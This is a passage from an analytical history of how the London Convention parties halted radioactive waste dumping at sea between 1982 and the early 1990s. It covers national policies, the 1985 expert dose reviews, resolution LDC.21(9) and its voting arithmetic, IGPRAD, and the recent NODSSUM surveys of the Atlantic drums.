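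The study used four illustrative sets of weightings for cost and radiological factors. Giving more weight to cost moves a cheap option with slightly higher doses up the ranking, and giving more weight to doses moves it down. A member of Parliament asked which set the government would recommend to Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company. The minister, William Waldegrave, declined to choose, saying it was neither necessary nor advisable to recommend precise weightings (Hansard, 1986). His answer was defensible, but it meant the study could inform a choice between land and sea without settling it.

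The government made part of that choice in May 1988, when an MP asked what would happen to the waste prepared for dumping in 1983. The energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, replied that Britain would not resume dumping drummed waste. The drums would go to a deep repository on land, which Nirex had yet to develop (Hansard, 1988). Parkinson said the government remained "in no doubt" that sea disposal made good sense for some kinds of waste, and that it would keep the option open for large items from dismantled nuclear installations.

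By then, ministers had also begun to describe the suspension differently. In May 1989 one told Parliament that "a non-binding moratorium has been in place since 1983" (Hansard, 1989). The same minister said that the government had not decided what to do with its old nuclear submarines, although Ringius reports that ministers that year rejected a defence ministry proposal to dump them at sea.

### The Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland

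The Dutch government suspended its dumping in September 1982, five months before the London vote and less than a month after the drums hit the dinghy. A spokesman for its environment ministry said the ministry was convinced that dumping was safe, "but it is clear that our society does not want ocean-dumping". For two years, the waste had reached the ships only because police held back protesters, and environmental concerns were becoming more important in Dutch politics.

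The Dutch suspension was less firm than it sounded, since the government told the London meeting that it might still dump in 1983. By the 1985 meeting it was developing alternatives on land and had come out against dumping. Public opposition had made the government look for storage, which allowed it to give up dumping for good.

In Belgium, local protest alone did not change policy. Demonstrators at Zeebrugge damaged instruments on the bridge of a departing freighter in 1980, and in 1982 the mayor of Bruges tried to stop waste from passing through the city's territory. The national government overruled the mayor and dumped as planned that summer. It stopped dumping only when the shared ship could not sail. Switzerland has no coast and needed other countries' ports and ships, so it was at least as exposed to a boycott. But the Swiss had already planned to stop in 1984, so the boycott may have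 prevented only one season of dumping. In both countries the waste stayed on land, but the timing does not suggest that new storage had persuaded either government to stop.

### Japan's repeated postponements

Japan postponed its Pacific trial in February 1981, two years before the vote. Besides the petition to Tokyo and the protests at the safety meetings, the island governments had also appealed to other governments. In the autumn of 1980 Papua New Guinea's foreign minister warned the United Nations General Assembly that dumping might be catastrophic in the long run. In October the governors of Hawaii, Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Marianas declared that their joint council "totally opposes" dumping nuclear waste anywhere in the Pacific Basin.

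The islands could also put pressure on Japan without winning an argument about radiation. The government of the Northern Marianas reportedly threatened to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing zone if the dumping began. Luther Carter, an American writer on nuclear waste whom Ringius quotes, thought that Japan's politically powerful fishing industry would probably "put a quick stop" to dumping that endangered its access to island waters. Carter also mentions Japanese investment in the islands and Japan's wish to live down its prewar reputation as the region's bully.

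Japan kept the plan in 1981, and officials still expected to run a small trial and then start full-scale dumping, probably in 1987 or later. In August 1984 officials of the Science and Technology Agency reportedly admitted they were prepared to break their promise to the islands and dump without consent. After an uproar in the region, the agency repeated that it would act only "with the understanding" of the Pacific nations.

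A year later, on 6 August 1985, eight South Pacific governments signed the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the region and forbade its members to dump radioactive waste there. The treaty made clear that Japan was unlikely to get the "understanding" it had promised to wait for, though it did not legally stop Japan, which was not a member and had chosen a site far north of the zone. As late as 1991, a Japanese diplomat told Ringius that Japan had no plans to dump but that its domestic law did not rule it out.

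### The statements of 1985

At the September 1985 meeting, Japan said it did not at present intend to dump without the consent of the Pacific region. It also argued that a small country with waste to dispose of had to be able to consider the sea, and that the option should remain open if studies showed it to be safe. France wanted the option reopened, and the United States, with Belgian and Swiss support, suggested ending the suspension. Britain argued that the evidence did not justify changing the Convention.

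None of these governments was about to dump waste at sea. Britain had not finished its study of the options, and its unions still opposed dumping. The US Navy had announced in 1984 that it would bury the reactor compartments of its retired submarines on government land, despite the higher cost. American law had also become a serious obstacle. Under the legislation of December 1982, anyone who wanted to dump low-level waste after the two-year moratorium needed an environmental assessment and then the approval of Congress within 30 days. If Congress did nothing in that time, the permit failed.

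The dumping states were therefore defending a right they were not using. The Netherlands voted to extend the suspension, Belgium and Japan abstained, and Britain, France, Switzerland and the United States voted against. The extension removed a future option for the states that lost the vote, but it did not interrupt any current operation.

### The vote, domestic pressure and storage

Official histories tend to credit the vote. OSPAR, the commission that administers the treaty protecting the North-East Atlantic, dates the change in approach to the voluntary moratorium of 1983. The minister's answer in April 1983 shows that Britain had not announced a ten-year moratorium, although Greenpeace's *Radioactive Waste Action Rijnborg Dumpship North Atlantic 1982* claims in a caption that the British and the Dutch did so early that year.

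The vote cannot explain the decisions that came before it. Japan postponed its trial in 1981, and the Dutch government and the American Congress acted in 1982. The vote also did not stop Britain from continuing its preparations in 1983. Each of these governments met resistance from people it depended on, such as voters, legislators, transport workers or the owners of fishing grounds. Protest did not always succeed, as in Belgium, but the Belgians depended on a ship that British seamen would not crew.

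Even so, the vote probably helped turn the loss of one summer's dumping into a lasting halt. The seamen passed their resolution a month after it, and the TUC could ask the government to respect an international decision as well as a union demand. The vote also came with the international review that Holliday's team later told Britain to wait for. Without that review, Britain could have held a short national inquiry, received much the same scientific findings, and tried to resume dumping in 1985, though the unions might still have stopped it.

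Storage on land is less likely to have caused the halt. The Dutch had none ready when they suspended dumping, and Britain still had no repository for its 1983 drums in 1988. But governments could argue for years over where to put the waste, because the quantities were small and the drums could be kept in a store in the meantime. The options study, quoted in Hansard (1986), put the cost of shallow burial at Drigg, an existing British site, at £25 per cubic metre. A near-surface trench would cost £125 for low-level and £615 for intermediate-level waste, and boreholes under the seabed £2,600. At about two tonnes per cubic metre, Britain's 3,500 tonnes would have filled some 1,750 cubic metres and cost about £4.5 million at the highest of these rates.

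That estimate is rough and probably too low, since the figures are for short-lived waste and the British drums contained long-lived alpha emitters that needed a deep repository. Still, for a government with a nuclear industry to run, avoiding a bill of a few million pounds a year was a weak reason to send in the armed forces against its own seamen.

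## What did the expert reviews find about the radiological risk?

Scientists had to calculate the dose that people would receive from the drums in the Atlantic, because it was far too small to distinguish from natural radiation. By 1985 they had estimated that even the most exposed person would receive less than a thousandth of the annual dose limit from the waste already dumped, and that the same waste would kill or severely harm about 1,000 people around the world over the next 10,000 years. The two estimates are compatible, but sea dumping looks trivial if only the first is considered.

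### From a drum to a dose

In *A comparison of doses from 137Cs and 210Po in marine food*, Aarkrog, Baxter and colleagues (1997) used recent measurements from the world's fishing areas to calculate the collective dose people received from man-made caesium-137 and natural polonium-210 in seafood. Doses from the drums were harder to estimate because much of the radioactive material had not yet leaked, so it could not be measured in seafood, and some of it would stay radioactive for thousands of years.

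Modellers dealt with this by linking three calculations, which Hagen and Ruegger, in *Deep-sea disposal*, set out in 1986 as staff members of the IAEA and the NEA:

1. They estimate how fast the drum corrodes, the lining breaks down and the waste dissolves. This gives the activity entering the sea each year.
2. They estimate how currents and mixing spread each substance, and how much of it sticks to mud and drifting particles. This gives its concentration in water and sediment, place by place and century by century.
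3. They estimate how much reaches people, mainly in seafood but also through beaches, sea spray, salt and drinking water taken from the sea.

The last step, calculating the dose to someone who eats fish, is a series of multiplications. Suppose that a litre of seawater contains a thousandth of a becquerel of a radioactive substance, and that a kilogram of fish contains 100 times as much as a litre of that water. Someone who eats 50 kilograms of this fish a year takes in 5 becquerels. If each becquerel delivers a tenth of a microsievert (a millionth of a sievert), the yearly dose is half a microsievert. These numbers are invented, but the real calculation has the same form. Modellers call the factor of 100 a concentration factor, and the IAEA compiled a set of them in 1985, using field measurements where it could.

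Modellers use the result to work out the dose to the people likely to be most exposed, such as those who eat the most fish from the most contaminated water, because if they are within the limit, everyone else is too. They also add up the doses of everyone, including people not yet born, to get the collective dose.

The ocean calculation was the least certain part. A joint scientific group of United Nations agencies recommended one kind of model for the water near the drums and another for the rest of the ocean. The IAEA ran both for each substance and used the higher predicted concentration. The NEA's modellers, who needed results for one site, compared two more detailed models with a simple average over the whole ocean basin. None of the three gave consistently higher or lower concentrations for all substances at all times, so the modellers could not ensure a cautious estimate by always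 using the same one.

Japan's assessment of its Pacific plan, described in Van Dyke's *Ocean Disposal of Nuclear Wastes*, shows how modellers tried to be cautious. The Japanese scientists modelled the North Pacific as a rectangular tank 12,000 kilometres long, 6,000 wide and 5 deep. They assumed that every drum would release all its contents on reaching the bottom and that nothing would stick to the mud. They also chose a low rate of sideways mixing, which keeps concentrations high, and a high rate of upward mixing, which brings the waste sooner to the surface waters where people fish.

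Van Dyke, a law professor at the University of Hawaii, thought the assumption about the mud was unrealistic, since research suggested that much of the waste would bind to sediment close to the drums. Japan argued that the assumption made the estimate more cautious, because waste stuck in mud 6,000 metres down would not hurt anyone. That is true for people as long as nothing carries the waste back up, but the assumption may understate the dose to animals living in the mud near the drums.

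The IAEA defined high-level waste by working through the same chain of calculations in reverse. Its experts started from a dose of 1 millisievert a year, after considerable argument over whether to use 5. The lower figure was the limit for the public in the latest recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow. The experts calculated how much of each substance could enter an ocean basin every year for 1,000 years without anyone exceeding that dose. They then divided by an assumed 100,000 tonnes of waste a year to get a limit per kilogram.

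Countries dumped less than 12,000 tonnes of waste in the Atlantic in 1982, and the waste dumped there from 1975 on had at most a tenth of the activity per kilogram that the definition allowed. For each class of substance, the countries were therefore dumping little more than one per cent of the amount the IAEA had treated as the maximum.

The experts could not agree, however, on how much of the 1 millisievert limit to allow for dumping. People also receive doses from power stations, reprocessing plants and other sources, so if dumping used up the whole limit, nothing would be left for the rest. Suggested ceilings for dumping ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. The IAEA chose none of them, because governments had not agreed how to divide doses to the world's population among different sources.

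### The reviews of 1984 and 1985

According to Van Dyke, Holliday's team estimated in its 1984 report that the highest individual dose from past dumping was 0.8 microsieverts. This was about 0.04 per cent of the average person's annual dose from natural sources in Britain, and less than a thousandth of the 1-millisievert limit. The team did not calculate a collective dose and wrote that "the total health detriment is uncertain".

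The following year, the NEA published the most thorough assessment of the Atlantic site, its *Review of the continued suitability of the dumping site for radioactive waste* (1985). According to its foreword, OECD rules required the NEA to reassess the site every five years. The 1980 review had rested on much thinner evidence, but this time the NEA could draw on a research programme begun in April 1981. Oceanographers had measured currents at the site and across the eastern Atlantic, tracked a float drifting in deep water, and taken seabed cores to see how particles and animals moved material. Biologists had looked for routes by which radioactivity might move up the food chain, and others had examined the fishery for black scabbardfish, which boats caught as deep as 1,500 metres.

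The reviewers concluded that, in terms of radiological protection, the site was suitable for another five years of dumping. According to Hagen and Ruegger, the reviewers set the maximum rate at ten times the 1978 to 1982 average. This was a strong endorsement, since those had been among the heaviest years of dumping at the site.

For the London Convention's own review, the Expert Panel of independent scientists prepared a draft report in early 1985. In June, scientific representatives of the parties discussed it in London as the Expanded Panel and produced the final version. Much of the report reviewed existing research, and Van Dyke says that many of its conclusions, including the collective dose, came from the NEA's work. The two reviews therefore do not independently confirm each other, and if the NEA's ocean model was wrong, the same error affected the panel's collective dose.

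The panel did, however, use the collective dose to estimate harm, which Holliday's team had not done. The table lists the panel's figures, as Van Dyke reports them, beside the individual doses.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Highest individual dose from past dumping (Holliday's team) | 0.8 microsieverts |
| Annual limit for members of the public | 1,000 microsieverts |
| Average yearly dose from natural sources in Britain | about 2,000 microsieverts |
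| Deaths or severe harm over 10,000 years from past Atlantic dumping | 1,000 cases |
| Added by each further year of dumping at the 1978–82 rate | 100 cases |
| Deaths or severe harm over 10,000 years from natural radiation | 2 billion cases |

The two estimates for dumping are roughly consistent. The 4.75 PBq dumped in 1982 was about a ninth of all the radioactivity ever dumped in the North-East Atlantic, so if past dumping causes 1,000 cases, another such year should add roughly 100. The panel noted that these numbers were much lower than those for natural radiation and also lower than those for fallout from past weapons tests.

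### How a tiny dose becomes a thousand cases

Scientists estimate deaths from radiation doses by multiplying the doses by a risk factor. *An Introduction to the Estimation of Risks Arising from Exposure* (Mobbs, Watson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the main effect of a low dose is to raise the chance of cancer, and that the risk factor gives the size of that chance per unit of dose. Scientists usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so half the dose carries half the risk and even a very small dose carries some.

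The panel's figure for natural radiation gives a rough idea of the factor it used. Take 5 billion people, slightly more than the world's population in 1985, and give each of them 2 millisieverts a year. Their collective dose is 10 million person-sieverts a year, or 100 billion over 10,000 years. For this to cause 2 billion cases, the risk must be 2 per cent per sievert. (If the panel assumed a larger population, it must have used a lower factor.)

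At a risk of 2 per cent per sievert, the 1,000 cases from past dumping correspond to a collective dose of 50,000 person-sieverts. Shared equally among 5 billion people for 10,000 years, that is a billionth of a sievert per person per year, one two-millionth of the dose from nature. Someone who received it over a 70-year lifetime would have about a 1 in 700 million chance of being harmed. But among 5 billion people, that chance amounts to about seven cases per lifetime, or 1,000 over the 143 lifetimes in 10,000 years.

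Denmark and New Zealand relied on this total in opposing dumping. It has an obvious moral appeal, because a death is no less serious when it is one among billions. Dumping also raised a question of fairness. Holliday's team had noted that the people at risk might belong to "a distant community deriving no direct benefit from Britain's nuclear programme", and most of them would not be born for centuries.

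Yet the total is much less certain than it looks. It amounts to one case every ten years worldwide, too few for any cancer registry to detect. It depends on the straight-line relation between dose and risk holding down to a billionth of a sievert, where nobody can test it, and on guesses about how many people will be alive in 7,000 years, what they will eat and whether they will be able to cure cancer. The panel's calculation shows that if the straight line holds and the ocean model is about right, the expected number of cases is around 1,000. That is a weaker claim than Van Dyke's, who writes of harm that "will be caused" by the waste.

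The NEA's favourable verdict depended on judging the risk to each person rather than the total harm. Its reviewers accepted dumping at up to ten times the 1978–82 rate for five years because no individual would come near the limit. If harm rises in proportion to the amount dumped, the panel's figure of 100 cases for each year of dumping implies that five years at the maximum rate would have caused about 5,000 more cases over 10,000 years, five times as many as all past dumping in the Atlantic.

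### "No scientific or technical grounds"

The most quoted sentence of the 1985 review states that "no scientific or technical grounds could be found" to treat sea dumping "differently from other available options" when one applies internationally accepted principles of radiation protection to radioactive waste disposal.

Accounts differ on who reached this conclusion. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) credited it to the independent Expert Panel. In 1994, in the same magazine, Sjoblom and Linsley credited it to the Expanded Panel. The minutes of the September 1985 Consultative Meeting record that the sentence had general support in the original panel but the Expanded Panel did not completely accept it. The minutes are better evidence because they date from the time and distinguish between the two panels. The 1994 account therefore overstates the agreement, since it suggests that the parties' scientific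 representatives had endorsed a sentence that some of them had resisted.

The sentence is also a weaker claim than it might seem. Under the accepted principles of radiation protection, a practice must do more good than harm, doses must be as low as reasonably achievable given economic and social factors, and no individual may exceed the dose limit. Applying these principles equally to land and sea means judging both by the same tests. Sea dumping easily met the dose limit. Whether its doses were as low as reasonably achievable depended on what else could be done with the waste, so it had to be compared with disposal on land.

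So the sentence was a good argument against the special prohibition on scientific grounds that Kiribati and Nauru had asked for in 1983, but it was not a finding that dumping was safe or better than burying the waste.

### Untested models, deep-sea animals and the missing comparison

Critics could fairly object that nobody had validated the models, since a forecast for the next 10,000 years cannot be checked and comparing models shows only whether they agree. The scientists were open about this. Van Dyke reports that all the review groups wanted more monitoring and more research on how radioactive substances interact with sediment, and acknowledged that nobody had studied some of the routes by which these substances could return to people.

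Holliday answered that the models might overestimate the risk, but a stronger answer is that the estimated dose was far below the limit. The estimate of 0.8 microsieverts for the most exposed person would have to be too low by a factor of 1,250 for that person to reach the annual limit. This answer doesn't apply to the collective dose, which has no limit. If the models understated doses by a factor of ten, the expected number of cases would be 10,000.

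The margin for people is also weak evidence that marine life was safe. The IAEA acknowledged in 1988 that its definition of waste unsuitable for dumping was designed to protect people. Waste on the deep seabed is far from people but, unlike waste buried in rock, has no impermeable barrier around it. Animals near the drums could therefore receive high doses while human doses stayed low. There were no generally accepted dose limits for other species, so reviewers had no equivalent of the 1-millisievert test. The IAEA published an assessment of the effects on living marine resources in 1988, three years after the panels had finished.

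This seems to me the weakest part of the 1985 case for dumping.

The reviewers could show that people were safe by a wide margin, but they had no agreed standard and few measurements for the animals nearest the waste. This is a limited objection, because the affected area would be small compared with the deep ocean, and harm to individual animals beside a drum would not necessarily threaten a population.

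The panel's reasoning depended on a comparison with land disposal, so the lack of one was the hardest gap to defend. In their 1985 resolution, published by the IMO, the parties noted "the absence of comparison between land-based and sea dumping options". Scientists had raised the same problem in the Pacific, where the regional group led by Michael Bacon of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution saw no significant safety concern in Japan's plan but criticised the Japanese for failing to compare it with the alternatives.

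The lack of a comparison with keeping the waste on land did not favour either side. Waste kept on land also exposes people to radiation, including the workers who handle it, and buried drums may leak into groundwater that people drink. A total of 100 cases from a year's dumping is a reason to stop only if keeping the waste on land would cause fewer. Britain attempted this comparison in its 1986 options study.

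### The IAEA's studies for IGPRAD

The IAEA took up some of these questions for IGPRAD, the intergovernmental panel that the parties set up in 1986. Sjoblom and Linsley single out three of its documents as the most important:

- IAEA's *Estimation of Radiation Risks at Low Dose* (1990) deals with the conversion of small doses into risks, the step on which the figure of 1,000 cases depends.
- IAEA's *Low Level Radioactive Waste Disposal* (1990) evaluates existing reports that compared disposal on land and at sea.
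- IAEA's *Risk Comparisons Relevant to Sea Disposal of Low Level Radioactive Waste* (1993) appeared in the year that IGPRAD finished its work.

The comparison that the parties had found missing in 1985 came five years later, in an evaluation of other people's reports. Sjoblom and Linsley write that none of the technical evidence presented to IGPRAD over seven years indicated "any significant radiological impact" from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. They worked for the IAEA, which had prepared much of that evidence, but their summary agrees with the earlier reviews on individual doses.

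The reviews use "properly conducted" to mean in line with the IAEA's recommendations, so their conclusion does not cover the reactors and liquid waste that the Soviet Union dumped in shallower water. The word "significant" also allows for some harm from the collective dose. Someone who compares 1,000 cases with 2 billion will find them insignificant, but someone who thinks of them as 1,000 people may not. More research on the ocean could change the estimate of 1,000, but governments would still have to judge whether the number was significant.

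### Measurements at the Atlantic site

Monitoring can test parts of the models, especially how fast the drums leak and how much radioactivity nearby animals take up, but not the estimates of collective dose, which consists mostly of future exposures too small to detect.

In its 1991 inventory, the IAEA reported that water, sediment and deep-sea animals from near the dump sites had shown no more radioactivity than weapons fallout would explain, except for occasional samples taken close to packages, which contained more caesium and plutonium. The 1992 survey that found raised plutonium-238 in the water was further evidence of leakage.

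Some scientists took measurements to check the 1985 review. According to the BODC, Britain's oceanographic data centre, they aimed to test some of the assumptions in the NEA's model and to estimate any leakage. They sampled sediment, surface water and bottom water on and around the site, along with animals, chiefly the rat-tail, a deep-sea fish. They also measured natural polonium-210 to work out the dose that marine organisms receive anyway. Where no dose limit has been agreed, comparing an extra dose with the natural one helps show how significant it is.

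Scientists paid less attention to the drums themselves. A photograph in the IAEA Bulletin shows a concrete drum half buried in sediment at a depth of 4,700 metres, with traces of animal life beside it. But after a French expedition in 1984, European countries did not track the drums' condition or exact location for four decades, according to *La fosa atlántica. Evaluación de los residuos radiactivos*, an article in Alfa, the magazine of Spain's nuclear regulator. Monitoring of radioactivity along the coast and in territorial waters continued.

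A mostly French team returned in 2025 with NODSSUM (Nuclear Ocean Dump Site Survey Monitoring), a project led by the physicist Patrick Chardon. The team sailed from Brest on *L'Atalante* on 15 June to assess the state of the drums and their effects on the surrounding ecosystems, according to the updated version of CNRS News' *Tracking radioactive barrels in the Atlantic* (2022). More than 200,000 drums lie between 3,000 and 5,000 metres down. The team planned to use UlyX, an autonomous diving robot on its first scientific mission, to map and photograph drums and find good places to take samples, according to Subatech's *NODSSUM Project*. On the second expedition, it planned to work close to the drums with either a remotely operated vehicle or a crewed submersible.

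That expedition took place in 2026. OSPAR's *2026 NODSSUM research cruise to historic dump site of low-level radioactive waste* (2026) places it in the Iberian deep, one of the sites used in the last years of dumping. The Week's *200K barrels of radioactive waste are leaking in the Atlantic* reports that scientists dived to collect samples, which should show how far any pollution extends and whether radioactivity has entered the food web. The headline states that the barrels are leaking, but the article says only that waste "may be slowly seeping" out.

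Leaking drums alone would not contradict the 1985 reviewers, since according to OSPAR the packages were meant to hold their contents for only a few years. The samples will be more informative if they show how much plutonium, americium and caesium has reached the mud and the animals, and how quickly the levels fall with distance from a drum. Levels far above the NEA's predictions would cast doubt on its model and on the panel's total, but only levels very far above the predictions would bring anyone who eats fish near the dose limit.

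## How did the debate move from radiation doses to wider grounds between 1985 and 1992?

When the Consultative Meeting opened in London on 23 September 1985, the suspension was about to end. In 1983 the parties had called for a halt only until they received the experts' final report, which they now had. Opponents of dumping needed to win a new vote after a review had put the dose to any one person far below the accepted limit. Two months earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that he was not aware of any proposal to extend the suspension (Hansard, 1985). By the end of the week the parties had extended it indefinitely, for reasons that had little to do with the dose calculations.

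### The September 1985 meeting

The experts' report had not narrowed the choice much. According to the minutes, the chairman set out seven possible outcomes for the meeting. The United States tabled one draft resolution and a group of countries led by Spain tabled another. The Americans saw no reason to continue the suspension now that the review was complete. Spain's group wanted the suspension to continue while new studies examined questions the review had left out.

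Delegates who disliked the Spanish text proposed amendments to set a time limit on the suspension or remove a paragraph on whether anyone could prove dumping harmless. The meeting rejected the amendments. The majority therefore knew that the suspension was open-ended and that the text shifted the burden of proof, and chose to keep both features.

The parties adopted the text as resolution LDC.21(9). The printed roll call lists 25 votes for, 6 against and 7 abstentions, and the Irish government gave the same figures in a parliamentary answer, Oireachtas' *Nuclear Dumping at Sea* (1986).

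| | February 1983 | September 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 19 | 25 |
| Against | 6 | 6 |
| Abstained | 5 | 7 |
| Parties answering the roll call | 30 | 38 |
| Support among votes for or against | 76% | 81% |
| Support among all who answered | 63% | 66% |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 20 | 26 |

The Netherlands, which was now developing storage on land, switched from voting against to voting in favour. West Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour. It planned to bury its waste deep underground, so it had little need to dump it at sea.

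Canada had supported the 1983 suspension, which would end when a particular report arrived, but it withdrew its support in 1985 because the new suspension had no such end point. France went from abstaining to voting against suspension, and Japan went from voting against it to abstaining.

The Dutch, German and Canadian changes together gave the suspension one extra vote. Most of the other five extra votes probably came from countries that had not taken part in 1983, since eight more parties took part in the roll call. The coalition grew mainly because more countries without a dumping programme took part, and only slightly because former dumpers changed their positions.

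### One vote short, twice

The 25 countries had enough votes to pass a resolution, but they would have been one vote short of amending the annexes. Article XV, reproduced by the legal database i-law, requires two-thirds of "those present" for an amendment, which meant 26 of the 38 countries. In 1983 the 19 supporters had also been one vote short. The coalition gained six votes over the next two and a half years, but higher attendance raised the threshold by six as well, from 20 to 26.

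The abstentions made the difference both times. If only votes for or against had counted, an amendment would have needed 17 votes in 1983 and 21 in 1985, and the coalition had more than that in both years. On the plain text of the treaty, a government could therefore help block a ban by abstaining, without openly defending dumping.

The actual threshold could have differed from this calculation. A delegation that was in the room but did not answer the roll call would still have counted as present, and two such delegations in 1985 would have raised the threshold to 27. The parties could also have adopted a narrower reading of "present" in their rules of procedure. It is even less certain that all 25 supporters would have voted for a permanent ban. They had voted for more time to study the question, and some may have wanted to see the results before deciding. If even a few did, an amendment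 would have failed by several votes.

A narrow vote for a ban would not have achieved much anyway, because any party could opt out within 100 days. The countries most likely to opt out included Britain, France and the United States, which had the largest nuclear programmes among those voting against. If they had, the ban would have bound mainly countries that did not dump.

Opponents of the suspension could not end it either, because a resolution to do so needed a simple majority and only six countries had voted against the suspension. Since there was probably no two-thirds majority to replace it with a ban, the suspension was likely to continue until a fair number of governments changed their position.

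### What the resolution contained

Resolution LDC.21(9), as published by the IMO, has eleven introductory clauses and seven numbered paragraphs, and uses the word "dose" only once, in a technical request to the IAEA. The parties "noted" the Expert Panel's findings without repeating any of them, including the finding that there were no scientific or technical grounds for treating the sea differently.

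Much of the introduction sets out other reasons for concern. The parties noted growing public concern, especially among people living near present or potential dump sites, without saying whether it was well founded. They may not have needed to, because under Article I of the Convention, which the resolution recalls, they had promised to prevent pollution liable to harm health or marine life, damage amenities or interfere with "other legitimate uses of the sea", such as fishing. Spanish and Irish fishermen had reportedly lost sales because buyers feared contamination, though it is a stretch to call this interference by pollution if the fish were clean.

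The parties also appealed to Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm declaration, which makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. This changed the argument from the size of the risk to who had the right to impose it. A Pacific islander could accept that the dose would be tiny and still ask why Japan should decide. But the resolution went further than Principle 21, which is about causing damage. The parties wrote that dumping "may adversely affect" the environment of others and treated that possibility as a contravention.

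The most useful passage for the Spanish side came from the Expert Panel, which had observed that social, economic and scientific factors are hard to measure on a common scale, and that "in the final analysis" social factors might outweigh purely scientific ones. The parties wrote this into the resolution. Britain could quote the panel on the lack of scientific grounds for a special prohibition, and Spain could now quote it on why that did not settle the matter. Both quotations were fair, because scientists can estimate the dose from a drum, but their training does not equip them to decide how much a country should defer to its neighbours' objections.

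In the first numbered paragraph, the parties agreed to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste to allow time for "a broader basis for an informed judgement" on amending the annexes. This is hard to reconcile with Article XV, under which amendments to the annexes "will be based on scientific or technical considerations". If the parties were to decide on amendments on the basis of political and social studies, Britain had good reason to object that the treaty did not provide for this. Supporters could reply that the article does not contain the word "only", so a decision with a scientific basis can also take other things into account. That reply holds if there is some scientific case for a ban, such as the estimate of collective dose, but it could not justify an amendment made on social grounds alone.

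The remaining paragraphs set out the work to be done:

- **Wider studies (paragraph 2).** A panel of experts would examine the political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping.
- **Land disposal (paragraph 3).** Further assessments would cover the options on land, with their costs and risks.
- **Proof of harmlessness (paragraph 4).** The studies would ask whether anyone could prove that dumping did no harm.
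- **Technical questions for the IAEA (paragraph 5).** The agency would consider whether to revise its definition of waste too radioactive to dump, how large a dose dumping as a whole should be allowed to cause, and below what level waste should not count as radioactive.
- **An inventory (paragraph 6).** The IMO would ask other agencies to record radioactive waste entering the sea from every source.
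- **Liability (paragraph 7).** The parties would develop procedures for deciding who was responsible for damage from dumping.

Some of these tasks were difficult. Governments were now asking the IAEA to set a maximum dose for dumping, which it had already declined to do because governments had not agreed on one. The lower threshold was also essential to any future ban, because everything is slightly radioactive, including the harbour mud that ports dredge up and dump at sea. Without a threshold, a ban on dumping radioactive waste could in theory have stopped ports from dumping this mud.

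The inventory was potentially awkward for other countries as well as those that had dumped waste, because "all sources" included the pipelines of coastal reprocessing plants. The Convention did not regulate these pipelines, which put far more radioactivity into the sea than the dumped drums did. The IAEA published its first inventory of dumped waste in 1991.

Liability was poorly suited to the harm the scientists had predicted. A court could deal with a contaminated fishery if someone measured the contamination, but not with a hundred extra cases of cancer or other severe harm spread over the whole world and 10,000 years, because nobody could tell which cases the dumping had caused.

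### Could anyone prove dumping harmless?

Paragraph 4 provoked the strongest objections. In it, the parties asked for studies of whether it "can be proven" that any dumping "will not harm human life and/or cause significant damage to the marine environment". The word "significant" qualifies damage to the marine environment but not harm to human life.

The Expert Panel had assumed that harm is proportional to dose, so dumping even a single drum carried some expected harm. Read literally, the question about human life therefore already had an answer. More research could raise or lower the panel's estimate of about 100 cases for each year of dumping, but the estimate could fall to zero only if scientists showed that very small doses were harmless, and no study large enough to show that was feasible.

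Waste disposal on land would fail the same test, since it also exposes some people to small doses. If governments had to prove that an option would harm nobody before using it, they could do nothing with the radioactive waste that already exists. It would have been more reasonable to require dumping states to show that the sea was no worse than the best option on land. Paragraph 3 came close to this when it called for a comparison.

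In paragraph 4, the parties asked for an examination of whether dumping could be proven harmless. They did not make proof a condition for resuming it, although critics sometimes read the paragraph that way. Under paragraph 1, the suspension would last until the studies in paragraphs 2 to 5 were complete, whatever their results. On a strict reading, it would have ended even if a panel had reported that nobody could prove dumping harmless. In practice, such a report would have given the majority an excellent argument for a ban.

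The resolution shifted the political burden of proof to the dumping states, but not the legal one. Because low-level waste remained on the grey list, whoever wanted to change the rules still had to make the case, as Britain had argued in 1983.

### An indefinite halt

Canada objected to the lack of a deadline, and critics of the resolution called it, with some justification, an indefinite halt. The parties had named no date and no person to certify that the studies were complete. Political and social studies have no natural end, since public attitudes change while researchers are examining them. The parties themselves would decide when they had enough evidence, and most had nothing to lose by waiting.

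The sequence was also somewhat unfair to the dumping countries. Both sides agreed to a scientific review in 1983, but when its findings largely favoured the dumping countries, the majority asked for a broader one. A government that had accepted the first review in good faith might reasonably wonder whether any result would satisfy the other side.

Supporters could answer that the first review was incomplete, since the parties themselves had recorded that the Expanded Panel found gaps in the science and that nobody had compared disposal at sea with disposal on land. They could add that waiting would do little harm, because no Western country was dumping and the drums could stay in storage for some years. A government could also reverse a decision to store the drums, whereas recovering thousands of leaking drums from a depth of four kilometres would be nearly impossible. This difference is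 a good reason to delay while doing so might produce useful information. It is a weaker reason if the studies never finish, because storage also has costs and somebody eventually has to dispose of the waste.

The resolution called for an indefinite halt but was still not binding, so a state that thought the majority was acting in bad faith could lawfully have issued a permit and sent out a ship.

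### IGPRAD

In 1986, under resolution LDC.28(10), the parties gave the studies to the Inter-Governmental Panel of Experts on Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea (IGPRAD). The Expert Panel had consisted of independent scientists, whereas IGPRAD's members came from governments. This suited the legal and political questions, on which independent oceanographers have no special authority, but it made agreement less likely because the governments that had disagreed at the Consultative Meeting could continue their dispute in the panel.

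IGPRAD worked slowly. The parties to the London Convention cited its final report in their November 1993 resolution as LC/IGPRAD 6/5, the IMO's numbering for a document of the panel's sixth meeting, so the panel met less than once a year. The IAEA's technical papers for the panel also took years, and one of the most important appeared only in 1993.

A faster timetable might not have helped much, given what the parties had asked for. They had accepted the Expert Panel's view that social and scientific factors can't be measured on a common scale, and had then commissioned studies of both to guide a single decision. IGPRAD could describe the cost of a repository, the expected number of cancers and the strength of opposition in Galicia or the Pacific, but it had no way to convert that opposition into an equivalent number of pounds or cancers. IGPRAD ended its work by giving the parties a set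 of options and leaving them to weigh the factors.

The delay favoured the opponents of dumping. While IGPRAD deliberated, the states that had been dumping waste had to make other plans for it that did not depend on the sea. Britain gave up dumping drums in 1988, five years before the panel reported. By the early 1990s, most of these governments had much less to lose from a ban than in 1983, whatever the studies found.

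### Repositories under the seabed

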